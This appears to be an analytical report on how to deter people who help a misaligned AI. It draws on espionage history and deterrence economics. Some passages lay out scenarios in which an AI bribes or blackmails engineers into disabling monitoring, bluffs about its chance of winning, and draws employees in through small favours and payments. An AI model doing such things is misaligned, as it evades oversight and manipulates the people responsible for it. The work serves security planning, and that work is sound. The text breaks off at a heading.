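# Why people who help an AI out of conviction would be harder to deter than people who are paid

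## The people who might help an AI, and what deterrence means

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that works against the interests of its developers, or of society, may need people to help it. Some might do so knowingly for money, because of a threat, or because they believe that the AI's success, freedom or rule would be right. One claim is that the believers would be the hardest to deter, because the prospect of prison would influence them less than the others and nobody could win them back with a better offer. There is little direct evidence about people who help an AI, so most of the evidence on this claim comes from research into terrorists, spies and disloyal employees.

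Suppose an AI system asks three engineers at the company testing it to leave a monitoring program switched off overnight. This is forbidden, but each of them does it. One does it for $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Another does it because the AI has read old emails about an affair and has threatened to send them to the engineer's spouse. The third has come to believe that the company is holding captive a being that deserves to be free, and would have done it for nothing. The damage is the same in each case, and the offence is roughly the same, but the company would have had different ways of preventing it. It could have offered a reward for reporting bribes, or promised discretion and help to anyone being blackmailed. It is less clear what the company could have offered the believer or threatened them with.

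In this report, a helper is someone who knowingly assists an AI system in acting against the interests of its developers or society. A paid helper does this for money, a coerced helper does it under threat, such as blackmail, and a committed helper does it out of belief. People often have more than one motive, so each label refers to the main one.

### What a misaligned AI would need people for

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. This can happen because a modern system's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, not from goals that developers write into it line by line. In 2023 the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* described preventing unintended goals as an unsolved technical problem. It said that for an AI system to reduce human control, it must have both a disposition to do so and the capabilities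 to succeed against countermeasures. People who help the system could supply some of the capabilities it lacks.

Access is probably the most valuable thing that people could give an AI. An insider is a person whose job gives them authorised access that they could misuse. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper that applies the methods of personnel security to AI, use the word more narrowly, for someone who betrays the trust placed in them. They point out that such people understand the organisation and its security, may have authority over others, and typically gain more access than their role gave them. Insiders need not be senior to be useful. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, observe that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while junior engineers work directly on the training process and attract less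 attention. A misaligned AI inside a company might already have considerable access. It would then need people mainly for steps that a human controls, such as approving a change, reading the logs or deciding on a shutdown.

An AI would also need people for physical work. The UK paper noted in 2023 that advanced AI existed almost entirely in the digital realm, and inferred that the most immediate risks would come through manipulating people or through flaws in software. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) can get round this limit by hiring someone. A hired person can drive a car, move an object or meet a stranger, and can also see, smell and taste things for the agent.

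An AI may also need people for money and legal standing. An agent needs card details or a login to hire anyone through an ordinary online platform, and according to Krook, a user has to provide them. The law treats an AI system as software or property, with no legal personality, so a person would normally have to sign the lease, open the bank account or register the company. The need for money is less certain than the need for legal standing, since the UK paper also considered that a system skilled at hacking might obtain funds and computing power without anyone's help.

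An AI might also benefit from advocates, though this is an inference. People decide whether to retrain an AI system or shut it down, and other people can lobby, sue or campaign against that decision. Most such advocacy is lawful, and much of it would have nothing to do with any AI's plans. Someone who argues in public that AI systems deserve rights is taking part in politics, and becomes a helper only by knowingly assisting a system that is acting against its developers or society.

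### Knowing and unwitting help

An AI could give much of the physical work to people who don't know what it is for. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents post jobs for human workers, such as taking a photograph, attending a meeting or reviewing a restaurant. In February 2026 one agent advertised for somebody to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. That errand was harmless, but a worker who accepts such a job sees only one step of a plan. If the plan were criminal, the worker's liability would probably depend on what they knew. Krook relies on the principle of the innocent agent, under which a person who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime lacks the intent needed to be guilty of it.

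Workers of this kind are not helpers in the sense defined above, and the threat of punishment can do little to deter them. It might make them more careful about which jobs they accept. Krook wants roughly this effect from a proposed reform that would make workers and users strictly liable (liable without proof of a guilty mind) when they take risks that are common knowledge. The boundary between these workers and helpers is also blurred. Martin and Mercer treat intention as a matter of degree, and a courier who suspects something and chooses not to ask falls somewhere in the middle. They also treat outside influence as a matter of degree, from insiders who direct themselves to insiders whom someone else manipulates, directs or coerces.

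The claim that committed helpers are harder to deter than paid ones matters less when an AI can use people who do not know what they are helping with. An AI that can hire unwitting couriers has little need for a committed helper to make deliveries. Committed helpers would matter most in jobs that unwitting workers cannot do because the work requires trusted access, judgement about what the AI is trying to achieve, or a willingness to carry on once the purpose is clear.

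### The concern on record

Governments and researchers have raised parts of this problem, but seldom the whole of it. The UK government (2023) published a discussion paper to inform that year's AI Safety Summit and said that it did not represent policy. The paper mentioned people who believe that highly advanced AI systems are the natural successors to humanity while explaining how a bad actor might deliberately give an AI system an objective that reduces human control. Such a person would start the trouble rather than merely assist with it. The phrase "AI sympathizers" comes from a Gizmodo news report on the paper, *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, which described the whole scenario as highly unlikely with the technology of the time. In October 2025, the head of the security service MI5 named autonomous AI systems that may evade human control as a potential future risk,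 according to the House of Lords Library.

Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker who might tamper with an AI system: nation states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They list ideology, recruitment by a foreign power and personal grievance as motives for insiders. They rate an insider attack as moderately likely and judge that severe legal consequences "provide some deterrence", though they don't base this on a count of cases. They exclude groups motivated by money because, they argue, tampering with an AI system earns little compared with theft or ransomware. That reasoning would not apply to a paid helper, whose money would come from the AI rather than from the attack.

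An insider who works for a misaligned AI combines two of the profiles Banerjee and Aarne describe, though this is an inference from what they wrote. They note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but to their knowledge no court has tested that law on employees who subvert an AI system through access they legitimately hold. An AI is not a foreign government, so prosecution might be less certain for a helper with no foreign ties than for a spy who did something similar.

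In October 2026, US authorities arrested an engineer at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a hidden audio recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room about two days after it was installed, and security cameras had shown the engineer near the room on several dates. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private talks and faces up to five years in prison if convicted. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reported that the trial will begin on 20 January 2027 and that the charges do not include espionage. Prosecutors had not said by mid-October what the recordings were for, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference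 room* (2026). The case is a sign that AI companies have to take insiders seriously, but it is not evidence about people who would help an AI out of conviction, because nobody has established an ideological motive and the charge does not concern help for an AI.

### Two kinds of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act before they commit it. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as dismissal or a prison term for sabotage. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so that there seems little point in trying. One such measure is a rule that two people must approve any change to a monitoring program. Each engineer in the example could still try to switch the program off, but would need a colleague to agree.

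A little arithmetic helps to show how the two differ. Suppose that a person goes ahead when

*s* × *G* > *p* × *L*

where *s* is the chance that the act succeeds, *G* is how much the person values success, *p* is the chance of capture and punishment, and *L* is what the punishment would cost them. Punishment works on the right-hand side and denial on the left. Let the punishment cost 400 units, and let the act be sure to succeed. A paid helper who values the bribe at 100 units goes ahead when the chance of capture is 20% (100 against 80) and holds back when it is 30% (100 against 120). A committed helper who values the AI's freedom at 1,000 units goes ahead even when capture is certain (1,000 against 400). With the chance of capture at 30%, the company could still stop this person, but only by cutting the chance of success below 12%. The numbers are invented, and they assume the very thing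 in dispute, which is that the believer sets a much higher value on success. But they do show that the claim could be true of punishment and a good deal weaker for denial.

*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research, further divides the threat of punishment into certainty (the probability that a crime leads to a legal penalty), severity (how harsh the penalty is) and immediacy (how soon it follows). Researchers know least about immediacy, which is hard to measure and has an unclear effect even in theory. Delay always helps a person who owes a fine, but someone who faces prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

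In the formula above, doubling the chance of capture has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but the evidence on actual crime looks different. Nagin describes a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that exposed people with felony records to much longer sentences for gun crimes and had no apparent deterrent effect. In California, people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, a modest effect for such a heavy penalty. But in a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which is official US guidance, reaches the same conclusion,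 but it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and so adds little independent support. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), a review from social psychology, also puts certainty first, and specifies that perceived risk is what matters. It adds that deterrence is a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance.

This is partly because arrest itself can do harm. Friends and family may disapprove, and the person may lose a job and a reputation, whatever sentence the court later imposes. Offenders also tend to know little about the penalties for particular crimes, as the National Institute of Justice points out. If the same is true of people who help an AI, a longer maximum sentence would deter them less than a better chance of being caught.

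This research may well not apply to an engineer who acts from conviction, because it covers fine defaulters, repeat felons and teenagers. Nagin also says that certainty of capture deters people only when it leads to a consequence they find distasteful. Most people find arrest distasteful, but a committed helper who thought the act was worth going to prison for, or whose friends admired it, might not mind arrest enough. Even near-certain capture would then deter them much less.

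### The premises behind the claim

The idea that committed helpers would be both the hardest to deter and the most dangerous depends on five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Believers discount punishment. Prison, dismissal and disgrace weigh less with them than with someone who wants to enjoy the money afterwards.
2. They refuse counter-offers. A developer can outbid a bribe or lift the threat of blackmail, but has nothing to trade for a conviction.
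3. They stay loyal. They go on helping when the work becomes dangerous, and they do not sell the AI out to investigators.
4. They keep secrets, from friends and colleagues as well as from the authorities.
5. They leave fewer traces, since there are no payments to follow and no threatening messages to find.

Only the premises about punishment and counter-offers are strictly about deterrence. Loyalty, secrecy and traces are relevant because they affect how likely a helper is to be caught. Someone who does not mind prison would be hard to deter, but if they talk about the plan online, a security team might still stop them in time.

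## Conviction, payment and coercion as motives

The three kinds of helper would stop for different reasons. The engineer who takes $50,000 to leave the monitoring program off would probably stop if the money ran out or if the company paid more for a confession. The engineer whose emails the AI has found would stop once exposure was no longer a threat, for instance because the spouse already knew about the affair. Neither change would affect the engineer who acts out of conviction, who would stop after concluding that the AI was not a captive being, that it did not deserve to be free, or that switching off the monitoring would do nothing to free it. The last conclusion would be enough even if the engineer still believed the AI deserved freedom.

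Nobody can run this test directly, because it concerns things that did not happen. Investigators have to infer the answer from what people did when their circumstances changed, such as whether a spy carried on after the payments stopped. The test is still useful because it separates conviction from several other motives that involve neither money nor threats.

Grievance is one motive. Someone who helps an AI because the company passed them over for promotion wants to hurt the company and may not care what happens to the AI. A promotion or an apology might have prevented the offence. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016), a review by a psychiatrist and a CIA veteran, reports that spies who resent their own agency often still see themselves as patriots and say they never meant to damage their country.

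Loyalty to a person is easier to confuse with belief. Michael Walker, a US Navy seaman who joined his father's spy ring in 1983, testified that he did it "for the money and to please my father". East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, sent agents to start romances with secretaries in West German offices, and some of the secretaries spied out of real affection. People with this motive stop when the relationship ends or when the other person asks them to. Someone fond of one AI system might likewise help it without having any opinion about AI systems in general. If the developer replaced that system with a new one, a person who believed in freedom for AIs would presumably want to free the new one too, while the fond person might lose interest.

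Some people spy for excitement or to feel important. These are personal rewards, so a helper motivated mainly by them would be more like a paid helper than a committed one. An employer could in principle offer recognition or more interesting work instead.

### Conviction and fanaticism

A person can also have strong convictions without being a fanatic. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three traits: complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. People can have more or less of each. The essay contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King Jr., who held views that were radical for his time but stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

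A committed helper might have none of the three traits. An engineer could think it 70% likely that an AI system suffers, have no ill will toward the company, refuse to hurt anybody and still leave the monitoring off. This person would be hard to bribe into stopping, but new evidence about the system might change their mind. A fanatic would be more likely to treat the same evidence as an enemy's trick. The premise that nobody can win believers back is therefore more plausible for fanatics than for people with convictions in general.

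### MICE

Intelligence officers often sort motives with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney and Irvin trace it to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a major in the KGB (the Soviet security service) who defected to the United States in 1979. They think the idea was probably popular before he published it. Money, coercion and ideology correspond roughly to paid, coerced and committed helpers. Levchenko used ego to mean a desire for challenge, adventure and excitement.

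Charney and Irvin consider MICE too crude to predict who will spy. Its categories came from common sense rather than research, and they make it easy to reduce a complicated case to a phrase such as "Ames was greedy". They also overlap. A spy may want money because it brings status, or adopt an ideology because it flatters them, in which case almost every motive except coercion is a form of ego. Ideology is especially hard to judge, since it can be the real reason for spying or an excuse for something the spy wanted to do anyway.

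The case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, shows that a single motive can leave much of a spy's behavior unexplained. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell some information for $50,000 and avoid bankruptcy, intending to do it only once. According to Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, the KGB's Victor Cherkashin paid him and then asked how the KGB could protect him without knowing who could inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source inside the Soviet Union. His debts explain why he went to the embassy but not why he gave up those names. Ames later said he had wanted the money because it meant he was not a failure. If so, he might have spied even if his employer had cleared his debts.

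Burkett wants recruiters to replace MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as the urge to return a favour and the wish to appear consistent. He uses them to reinterpret old cases, which makes it easy to find what he is looking for. He says, for example, that Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who sold secrets to the CIA, did so partly because his American handler reminded him of an older brother. That may be true, but nobody can check what Popov would have done with a different handler. Burkett's criticism of MICE is more convincing than his replacement for it. The MICE labels are good enough for naming somebody's main motive, but they mislead when people assume that there is only one.

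### What the figures on American spies show

The US Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the exposure of the Walker spy ring. PERSEREC has tried to count spies' motives. In its first report on spies, in 1992, it kept money, ideology and coercion but split ego into three: disgruntlement, ingratiation (a wish to please somebody), and thrills or self-importance.

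*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the count to 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Coders used open sources to assign each person one or more motives, ranked by importance, and Herbig calls this ranking subjective. For some of the spies, the only evidence of motive was what they said after arrest, when people tend to view their own past generously.

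The table shows how many people had each motive as their only or main one. The numbers in brackets also include people who had it as a lesser motive.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (41) | 47 (58) | 25 (37) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (17) | 13 (18) | 24 (30) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17) | 5 (22) | 10 (20) |
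| Ingratiation | 5 (6) | 7 (12) | 7 (22) |
| Coercion | 5 (7) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Thrills | 1 (10) | 1 (10) | 0 (5) |
| Recognition | 0 (2) | 1 (7) | 1 (18) |

In Herbig's summary, money accounts for 41% of all the motives that the coders recorded in the earliest period, 45% in the 1980s and 28% since 1990. A spy with three motives counts three times in these figures. As a share of people, money played some part for 60%, then 78%, then 55%. So money did become less common after the 1980s, but the latest group was only a little below the earliest one. Most of the larger drop in the share of motives, from 41% to 28%, comes from a rise in the number of motives per person, from about 1.5 to 2. Counting people instead of motives also raises the figure for divided loyalties since 1990 from 22% to 45%. As a main motive, divided loyalties had almost caught up with money in that period, at 24 people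 against 25.

Mixed motives were common. Only 100 of the 209 had a single motive, and that share fell from 44 of 68 in the earliest group to 22 of 67 in the latest. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who gathered secrets for China, mainly wanted money, but he also felt loyal to China and enjoyed the double life. One of his sources, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, wanted money, Kuo's friendship and a future job. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan because Kuo had lied to him. Someone helping an AI could be just as wrong about whom or what they were helping.

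Coercion was rare. It was the main motive for five people, all of whom began before 1980, and played some part for six more. Herbig attributes the decline to two changes. After the Berlin Wall fell, communist governments could no longer threaten people's relatives in Eastern Europe, and as Americans became more accepting of homosexuality, the threat to reveal it lost much of its power. Recruiters' preferences may also matter. Burkett says that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents tend to be resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment.

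The figures cover only what human spy agencies did with the threats available to them, so they are not evidence that coerced helpers would be rare for an AI. A misaligned AI that could read a company's internal messages might find more compromising material than any foreign agency had, and it might have no money to offer instead.

### Two traps in the figures

Divided loyalties are a different motive from ideology. Herbig defines them as a commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States, and says the other loyalty is usually to a nation state. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, grew up in British Palestine and fought for Israel's independence. Between 1979 and 1985 he let an Israeli official photograph about 150 classified documents, and took no money for it. He told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United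 States. He acted out of attachment to a place and its people, which did not require a theory of how the world should be run.

Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn are closer to what most people mean by ideological spies. They spied for Cuba for three decades without pay, out of commitment to its revolution. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said she felt "morally obligated" to help Cuba defend itself against American policy. Herbig counts Kadish, Montes and the Myerses together as people with divided loyalties. Of the 30 such people in the latest group, 17 were naturalised citizens, many of whom probably had family or cultural ties to the country they helped. But the other 13 were born in the United States, and Herbig warns against explaining the growth in divided loyalties by immigration alone. The later cases also cover a wider range of offences, including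 illegal exports and working as an unregistered foreign agent.

The Myerses are probably a better comparison than Kadish for people who might help an AI. An AI has no homeland where a helper might have grown up or left relatives behind. Some of the spies with divided loyalties therefore had a motive with no close equivalent among people who would help an AI out of conviction, so the number of such spies is a poor guide to how many of these helpers to expect.

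The share of spies who went unpaid is not a reliable measure of how many acted from belief, because the authorities caught many of them before they could be paid. Herbig reports that 68% of the latest group received nothing, but this percentage covers only the 50 people whose payment is known. Across all three periods, 94 people went unpaid. The authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could pass anything on, another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for money, and the remaining 24 fit neither description. Some of the 46 may also have acted from belief, but an early arrest doesn't show whether a person would have turned the money down.

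Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, had already found this pattern among 150 spies, almost half of whom received nothing, usually because they were intercepted quickly. Among spies who claimed a single motive, three-quarters of those in the military said it was money, compared with a quarter of the civilians. AI companies employ civilians, so bribery may be a smaller part of their problem than the overall figures suggest, though this inference is weak because the jobs are so different. Both studies also cover only spies whom the authorities publicly identified, so they undercount believers if believers are harder to find than people with unexplained cash.

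### The atomic spies

The people who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union are a useful comparison for insiders at an AI company. The project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed specialists who had trusted access and knew their work might change the world. About 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian effort, but only a few hundred could have given away secrets of sweeping importance, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a US congressional study. Soviet intelligence needed somebody with the right training and access who was willing to help. It found several such people, who helped for different reasons.

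Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, is the clearest case of conviction. He had sympathised with communism since his student days. Soon after he joined the British bomb project, he contacted a Soviet agent on his own initiative, and he later spied at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapons. He accepted small sums for expenses, which Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor* puts at $280 in all. The congressional committee did not think money was an important inducement for him.

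In the statement he signed in January 1950, extracted in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said he had first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on an atomic bomb was going on. When they asked for details, he gave them mainly the results of his own research. At Los Alamos he passed on the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he called the worst thing he had done. After the war he moved to Harwell, the British atomic research centre, where he grew uneasy and began to hold some information back. He handed over material for the last time in early 1949.

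By this account, Fuchs stopped because his outlook changed. Most of his earlier friends in England had been left-wing, but at Harwell he met people of all kinds and came to admire the firmness with which many of them led decent lives. Nobody had outbid the Soviets, and nearly a year passed between his last delivery and his confession. But Fuchs gave this account to a British investigator when he was likely to go to prison, so he had good reason to stress his doubts. The historian John Earl Haynes says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017) that Fuchs played down what he had done for the Soviets after returning to England.

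Theodore Hall, a young communist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, also volunteered. He learned what Los Alamos was for only when he got there, so he could not have taken the job planning to betray the project. On leave in the autumn of 1944, he went looking for Soviet intelligence. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that this took a lot of trouble, since a volunteer could not just walk into the embassy and ask for a spy. Because Hall made the approach, a bribe or a threat is unlikely to have started it. His case also shows that people may not act on a conviction until they get access to something important.

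David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, is harder to classify. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16, so he held the beliefs, but he did not volunteer to spy. According to Haynes, Greenglass's sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius, who ran a spy network, first recruited Greenglass's wife Ruth, who then went to New Mexico to persuade him. He also willingly took money, first $150 and eventually $850 in total, and the congressional committee thought it may have been a real factor in his case. He might well not have spied if his relatives had not asked.

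Family loyalty also shaped what Greenglass did after the FBI confronted him in 1950. He confessed within a day or two and named his brother-in-law as his recruiter. His wife, Ruth, faced prison too, which would have left their children without either parent, and Haynes believes the couple cooperated fully to prevent this. A committed communist without a family might not have felt the same pressure.

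Even believers could refuse to make modest sacrifices for the cause. Russell McNutt, an engineer and the son of a founder of the Kansas Communist Party, passed on information about a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from the office in New York where he was helping to design it. His employer and the KGB both wanted him to move to Oak Ridge. Haynes says that he refused because he had a family, did not care for the place and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York. Conviction may have been his main motive for committing a serious crime, but he still weighed it against ordinary comforts. In the earlier formula, someone like McNutt would place a high value on success, but other considerations could still outweigh it.

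Soviet officers approached the British physicist Allan Nunn May in Canada because they knew he was a communist, and he seems to have had several justifications for helping them. The committee found signs that he believed an ally deserved help, that scientists ought to share what they know, and that atomic research could help a poorer country develop. None of these beliefs required him to wish harm on Britain. Someone who helps an AI out of conviction might similarly think the work benefits everyone and be surprised to hear it called an act against society. The committee also theorized that the spies were childishly arrogant and lacked a liberal education. It was writing in 1951, at a very hostile stage of the Cold War, and its record of who approached whom and who took what is more useful than these theories.

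### How motives change

Soviet intelligence routinely gave small amounts of cash to agents who had not asked for any, which the committee described as a standard technique. The money drew the agents further in, signalled that they were under Soviet control, and could be used to blackmail them later. A believer who has accepted such a payment has an additional reason to continue, because stopping might bring exposure. May had to take $500, and if he had lost his faith in communism the next day, he would still have had to worry about being exposed. An AI could do the same to a committed helper by sending a little money or keeping a record of what the person had done, though this is an inference from the Soviet practice.

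Money can also weaken a conviction. During the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, told its recruiters in capital letters not to try to buy people. Burkett argues that officers who assume an agent is motivated by money can make a committed person feel like hired help. He quotes Christopher Felix, a former operations officer who had often seen Americans cut off agents' funds to discipline them and thought that this reduced an agent to "a mere pensioner".

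People who start for money often find more respectable reasons afterwards. In a US government study called Project Slammer, researchers interviewed 30 imprisoned spies at length. Charney and Irvin report that the spies generally did not think of themselves as bad people or traitors. They had come to see espionage as their only option and as a crime with almost no victims, and they showed no remorse until after their arrest. Most had not considered spying until they were already in a position of trust. Their explanations may reflect how they came to terms with spying more than why they began.

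Burkett describes how a recruiter can use this need for justification. The recruiter first gets a contact to agree that two countries would benefit from informal conversations, then asks for something trivial, such as an internal telephone directory. Once the contact has handed that over for the sake of better understanding, it is easier to hand over something secret for the same reason. Burkett compares this with how Chinese interrogators treated captured American airmen during the Korean War. The interrogators had them write that life in the United States was imperfect, then expand on the statement and defend it. Some eventually confessed to war crimes that had not happened, and many of those who confessed believed their confessions for a time.

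An AI system could lead an employee through similar steps, beginning with a harmless favour and a conversation about whether the company treats its systems fairly. Someone who began for a small reward might then come to believe that the cause was just. By the original test, this belief is only an excuse if the person would stop as soon as the reward did, and in that case a better offer could still draw them away.

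Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who passed secrets to Moscow on and off for 15 years, wanted money but also came to depend on his handlers. When they failed to answer a signal in 2000, he wrote to complain about the silence, and he later assured them that he had proved "inveterately loyal" and had risked his life to help them. His letters show little sign of a belief in communism or in Russia, but they do show that he was interested in more than his fee. The FBI probably could not have won him back just by matching it.

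## Why threats and offers carry less weight with the committed

Robert Hanssen wanted both money and the regard of his handlers, but the formula given earlier has room for only one kind of gain. A fuller version makes it easier to see where paid and committed helpers differ. It follows the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* treats offenders as people who compare what a crime would bring them with the punishment they risk. Adapted to helpers, the rule is that a person helps an AI if

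*w* + *sV* + *E* > *pS*

Here *w* is pay that the person keeps whatever happens, and *E* is the value to them of doing their duty, which they get even if the AI fails. As in the earlier formula, *p* is the chance of punishment and *s* is the chance that this person's help brings about the AI's success. The harm from punishment is now *S* instead of *L*, and the value of the AI's success is now *V* instead of *G*.

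Suppose that an engineer who leaves the monitoring off faces a 30% chance of punishment, and that prison, lost earnings and disgrace would together be as bad as losing $1 million. The expected loss is $300,000, so an engineer with no other reason to help would turn down $200,000 from the AI. A believer takes no money but values the AI's freedom at $2 million and thinks that leaving the monitoring off has a 50% chance of bringing it about. That is an expected gain of $1 million, so the believer goes ahead. Deterring them would take a punishment as bad as losing more than $3.33 million.

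As before, reducing the chance of success does more to deter the believer. If the company's precautions cut that chance from 50% to 10%, the believer expects to gain only $200,000 and holds back. The same precautions have no effect on someone who is paid in advance or for the act alone. An engineer who receives $400,000 for switching off the monitoring will do it whether or not this frees the AI. The precautions would matter to the engineer if the payment depended on the AI getting free.

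Suppose the believer also has a sense of duty, so that doing the right thing is worth another $500,000 to them even if they fail. With a 10% chance of success, the total is $700,000, still well above the threat. If precautions made success impossible, the $500,000 would remain, and the punishment would have to cost the believer more than $1.67 million to outweigh it.

The table gives the expected gain in each case, in thousands of dollars. The last row adds a complication explained below.

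| Situation | Threat | Paid helper | Believer | Believer with a sense of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success | 300 | 200, refuses | 1,000, helps | 1,500, helps |
| 10% chance of success | 300 | 200, refuses | 200, refuses | 700, helps |
| 10% chance of success, and a 50% chance that the AI prevails before anyone is punished | 150 | 200, helps | 200, helps | 700, helps |

These numbers, also invented, illustrate two kinds of conviction that call for different responses. A believer who wants a result gives up when it is out of reach, but one who wants to have done the right thing may carry on even then.

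### How much one person can change

In most political causes, one person has almost no effect on the outcome. In a paper that Econlib summarises, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that people therefore have little reason to join a revolution for the benefits a new regime would bring. A believer who values success at $2 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference can expect to gain $2 by joining.

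*Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) reviews fifty years of attempts to explain why revolutions happen anyway. One explanation is that participants get private rewards. Others involve leaders, gaps in what people know about each other, and bandwagon effects, in which people join because others have. Courtois and colleagues find none of these entirely satisfactory. A strong sense of duty would also explain why people take part, since someone acting from duty has a reason to join even if doing so won't change the outcome.

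Unlike someone in a crowd, an insider at an AI company might have access that the AI's plan depends on, so that one person's help could decide whether the plan works. This is an inference, but it suggests that conviction is more dangerous in an insider than in a protester, and that the company has more to gain by making the insider's help useless. An outsider who sends a misaligned AI $50 probably knows that it makes almost no difference. Those who send it anyway are likely acting from duty or for the pleasure of taking part, so making the plan less likely to succeed would not discourage them much.

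People who care more about success may also think it more likely. In Bueno de Mesquita's (2017) model of regime change, citizens judge how many others oppose the government partly from their own feelings. More extreme citizens are therefore more willing to join an attempt to replace the regime, both because they care more about replacing it and because they are more confident that others will join them. An engineer who feels strongly that an AI system is a captive might similarly overestimate how many colleagues agree. If so, the believer's 50% could be an honest mistake, and learning that nobody else on the team shares the view might do more to stop them than a longer prison sentence.

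### Expecting the AI to win

Unlike an ordinary criminal, a person who helps an AI might expect the crime to end the courts' power to punish them, if they think the AI could take control first. If *p* is the chance of punishment without a takeover, *S* is the severity of the punishment, and *q* is the chance that the AI takes control first, the expected punishment falls from *pS* to *p*(1 − *q*)*S*.

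In the example, a *q* of 50% halves the threat to $150,000. The engineer who turned down $200,000 would now accept it, even without admiring the AI or wanting it to win. The engineer's decision changes once *q* reaches one in three. The halved threat is also too weak to stop the believer whom the company's precautions had deterred (see the last row of the table). Expecting the AI to win can therefore weaken deterrence for every kind of helper, whether or not they believe in its cause.

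Confidence in victory could even make some believers less useful. A believer who is sure the AI will win has little fear of the law, but also little reason to think their own help would change the outcome, so they might decide to wait. Paid helpers don't have this reason to wait, because they get the money only if they take part.

An AI would have good reason to encourage this kind of confidence. If the engineer in the example saw no chance of the AI winning, it would have to pay them more than $300,000. If it could persuade them that it had an even chance of winning before any trial took place, it would need to pay only a little over $150,000. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a revolutionary vanguard must similarly convince citizens that success is likely enough to be worth the risk. An AI might do this simply by bluffing about its abilities or the number of people already helping it. This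 application to AI systems is speculative.

### Two threats at once

A coerced helper weighs one threat against another. If *t* is the chance that the AI carries out its threat and *T* is what that would cost the person, the person helps when *tT* is greater than *pS*. Suppose the engineer with the compromising emails would pay $400,000 to keep them secret and is 90% sure the AI would send them. Refusing has an expected cost of $360,000 and helping has an expected cost of $300,000, so the engineer helps.

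A heavier penalty or a higher chance of being caught would deter someone blackmailed into helping over an affair. So would anything that made exposure less painful, such as telling the spouse first. Coerced helpers are in this sense the easiest to win back, because they would rather not be helping at all.

The balance can change after the first favour, since the AI can then threaten to reveal the favour as well as the affair. A severe penalty for helping, meant to deter the engineer, then makes it easier for the AI to force them to help again, unless they can expect leniency for coming forward. A helper who thinks the AI will win also has less to fear from a court and possibly more to fear from the AI.

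### Values that people refuse to trade

All these calculations assume that people weigh one thing against another. Courtois and colleagues quote the economist James Buchanan, who thought that rational choice theory was "the most vulnerable to criticism" when applied to revolutionaries and to people who sacrifice themselves in wars. It is vulnerable there because an analyst can fit the formula to any act of devotion after the event by making the value of duty, *E*, large enough, and the formula then explains very little.

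A rival account, which the anthropologist Scott Atran has done much to develop, is that people do not weigh some values against costs and benefits at all. A sacred value, which can be religious, like a holy site, or secular, like democracy, is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. Most parents who refused to sell a child would not say the price was too low, and a better offer would probably insult them.

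In the formula, adding a reward for giving something up or a penalty for holding on to it can only make a person more willing to give it up. But if the value is sacred, rewards and penalties might have no effect, or might make the person more determined, a result researchers call the backfire effect.

### Offers and threats that backfire

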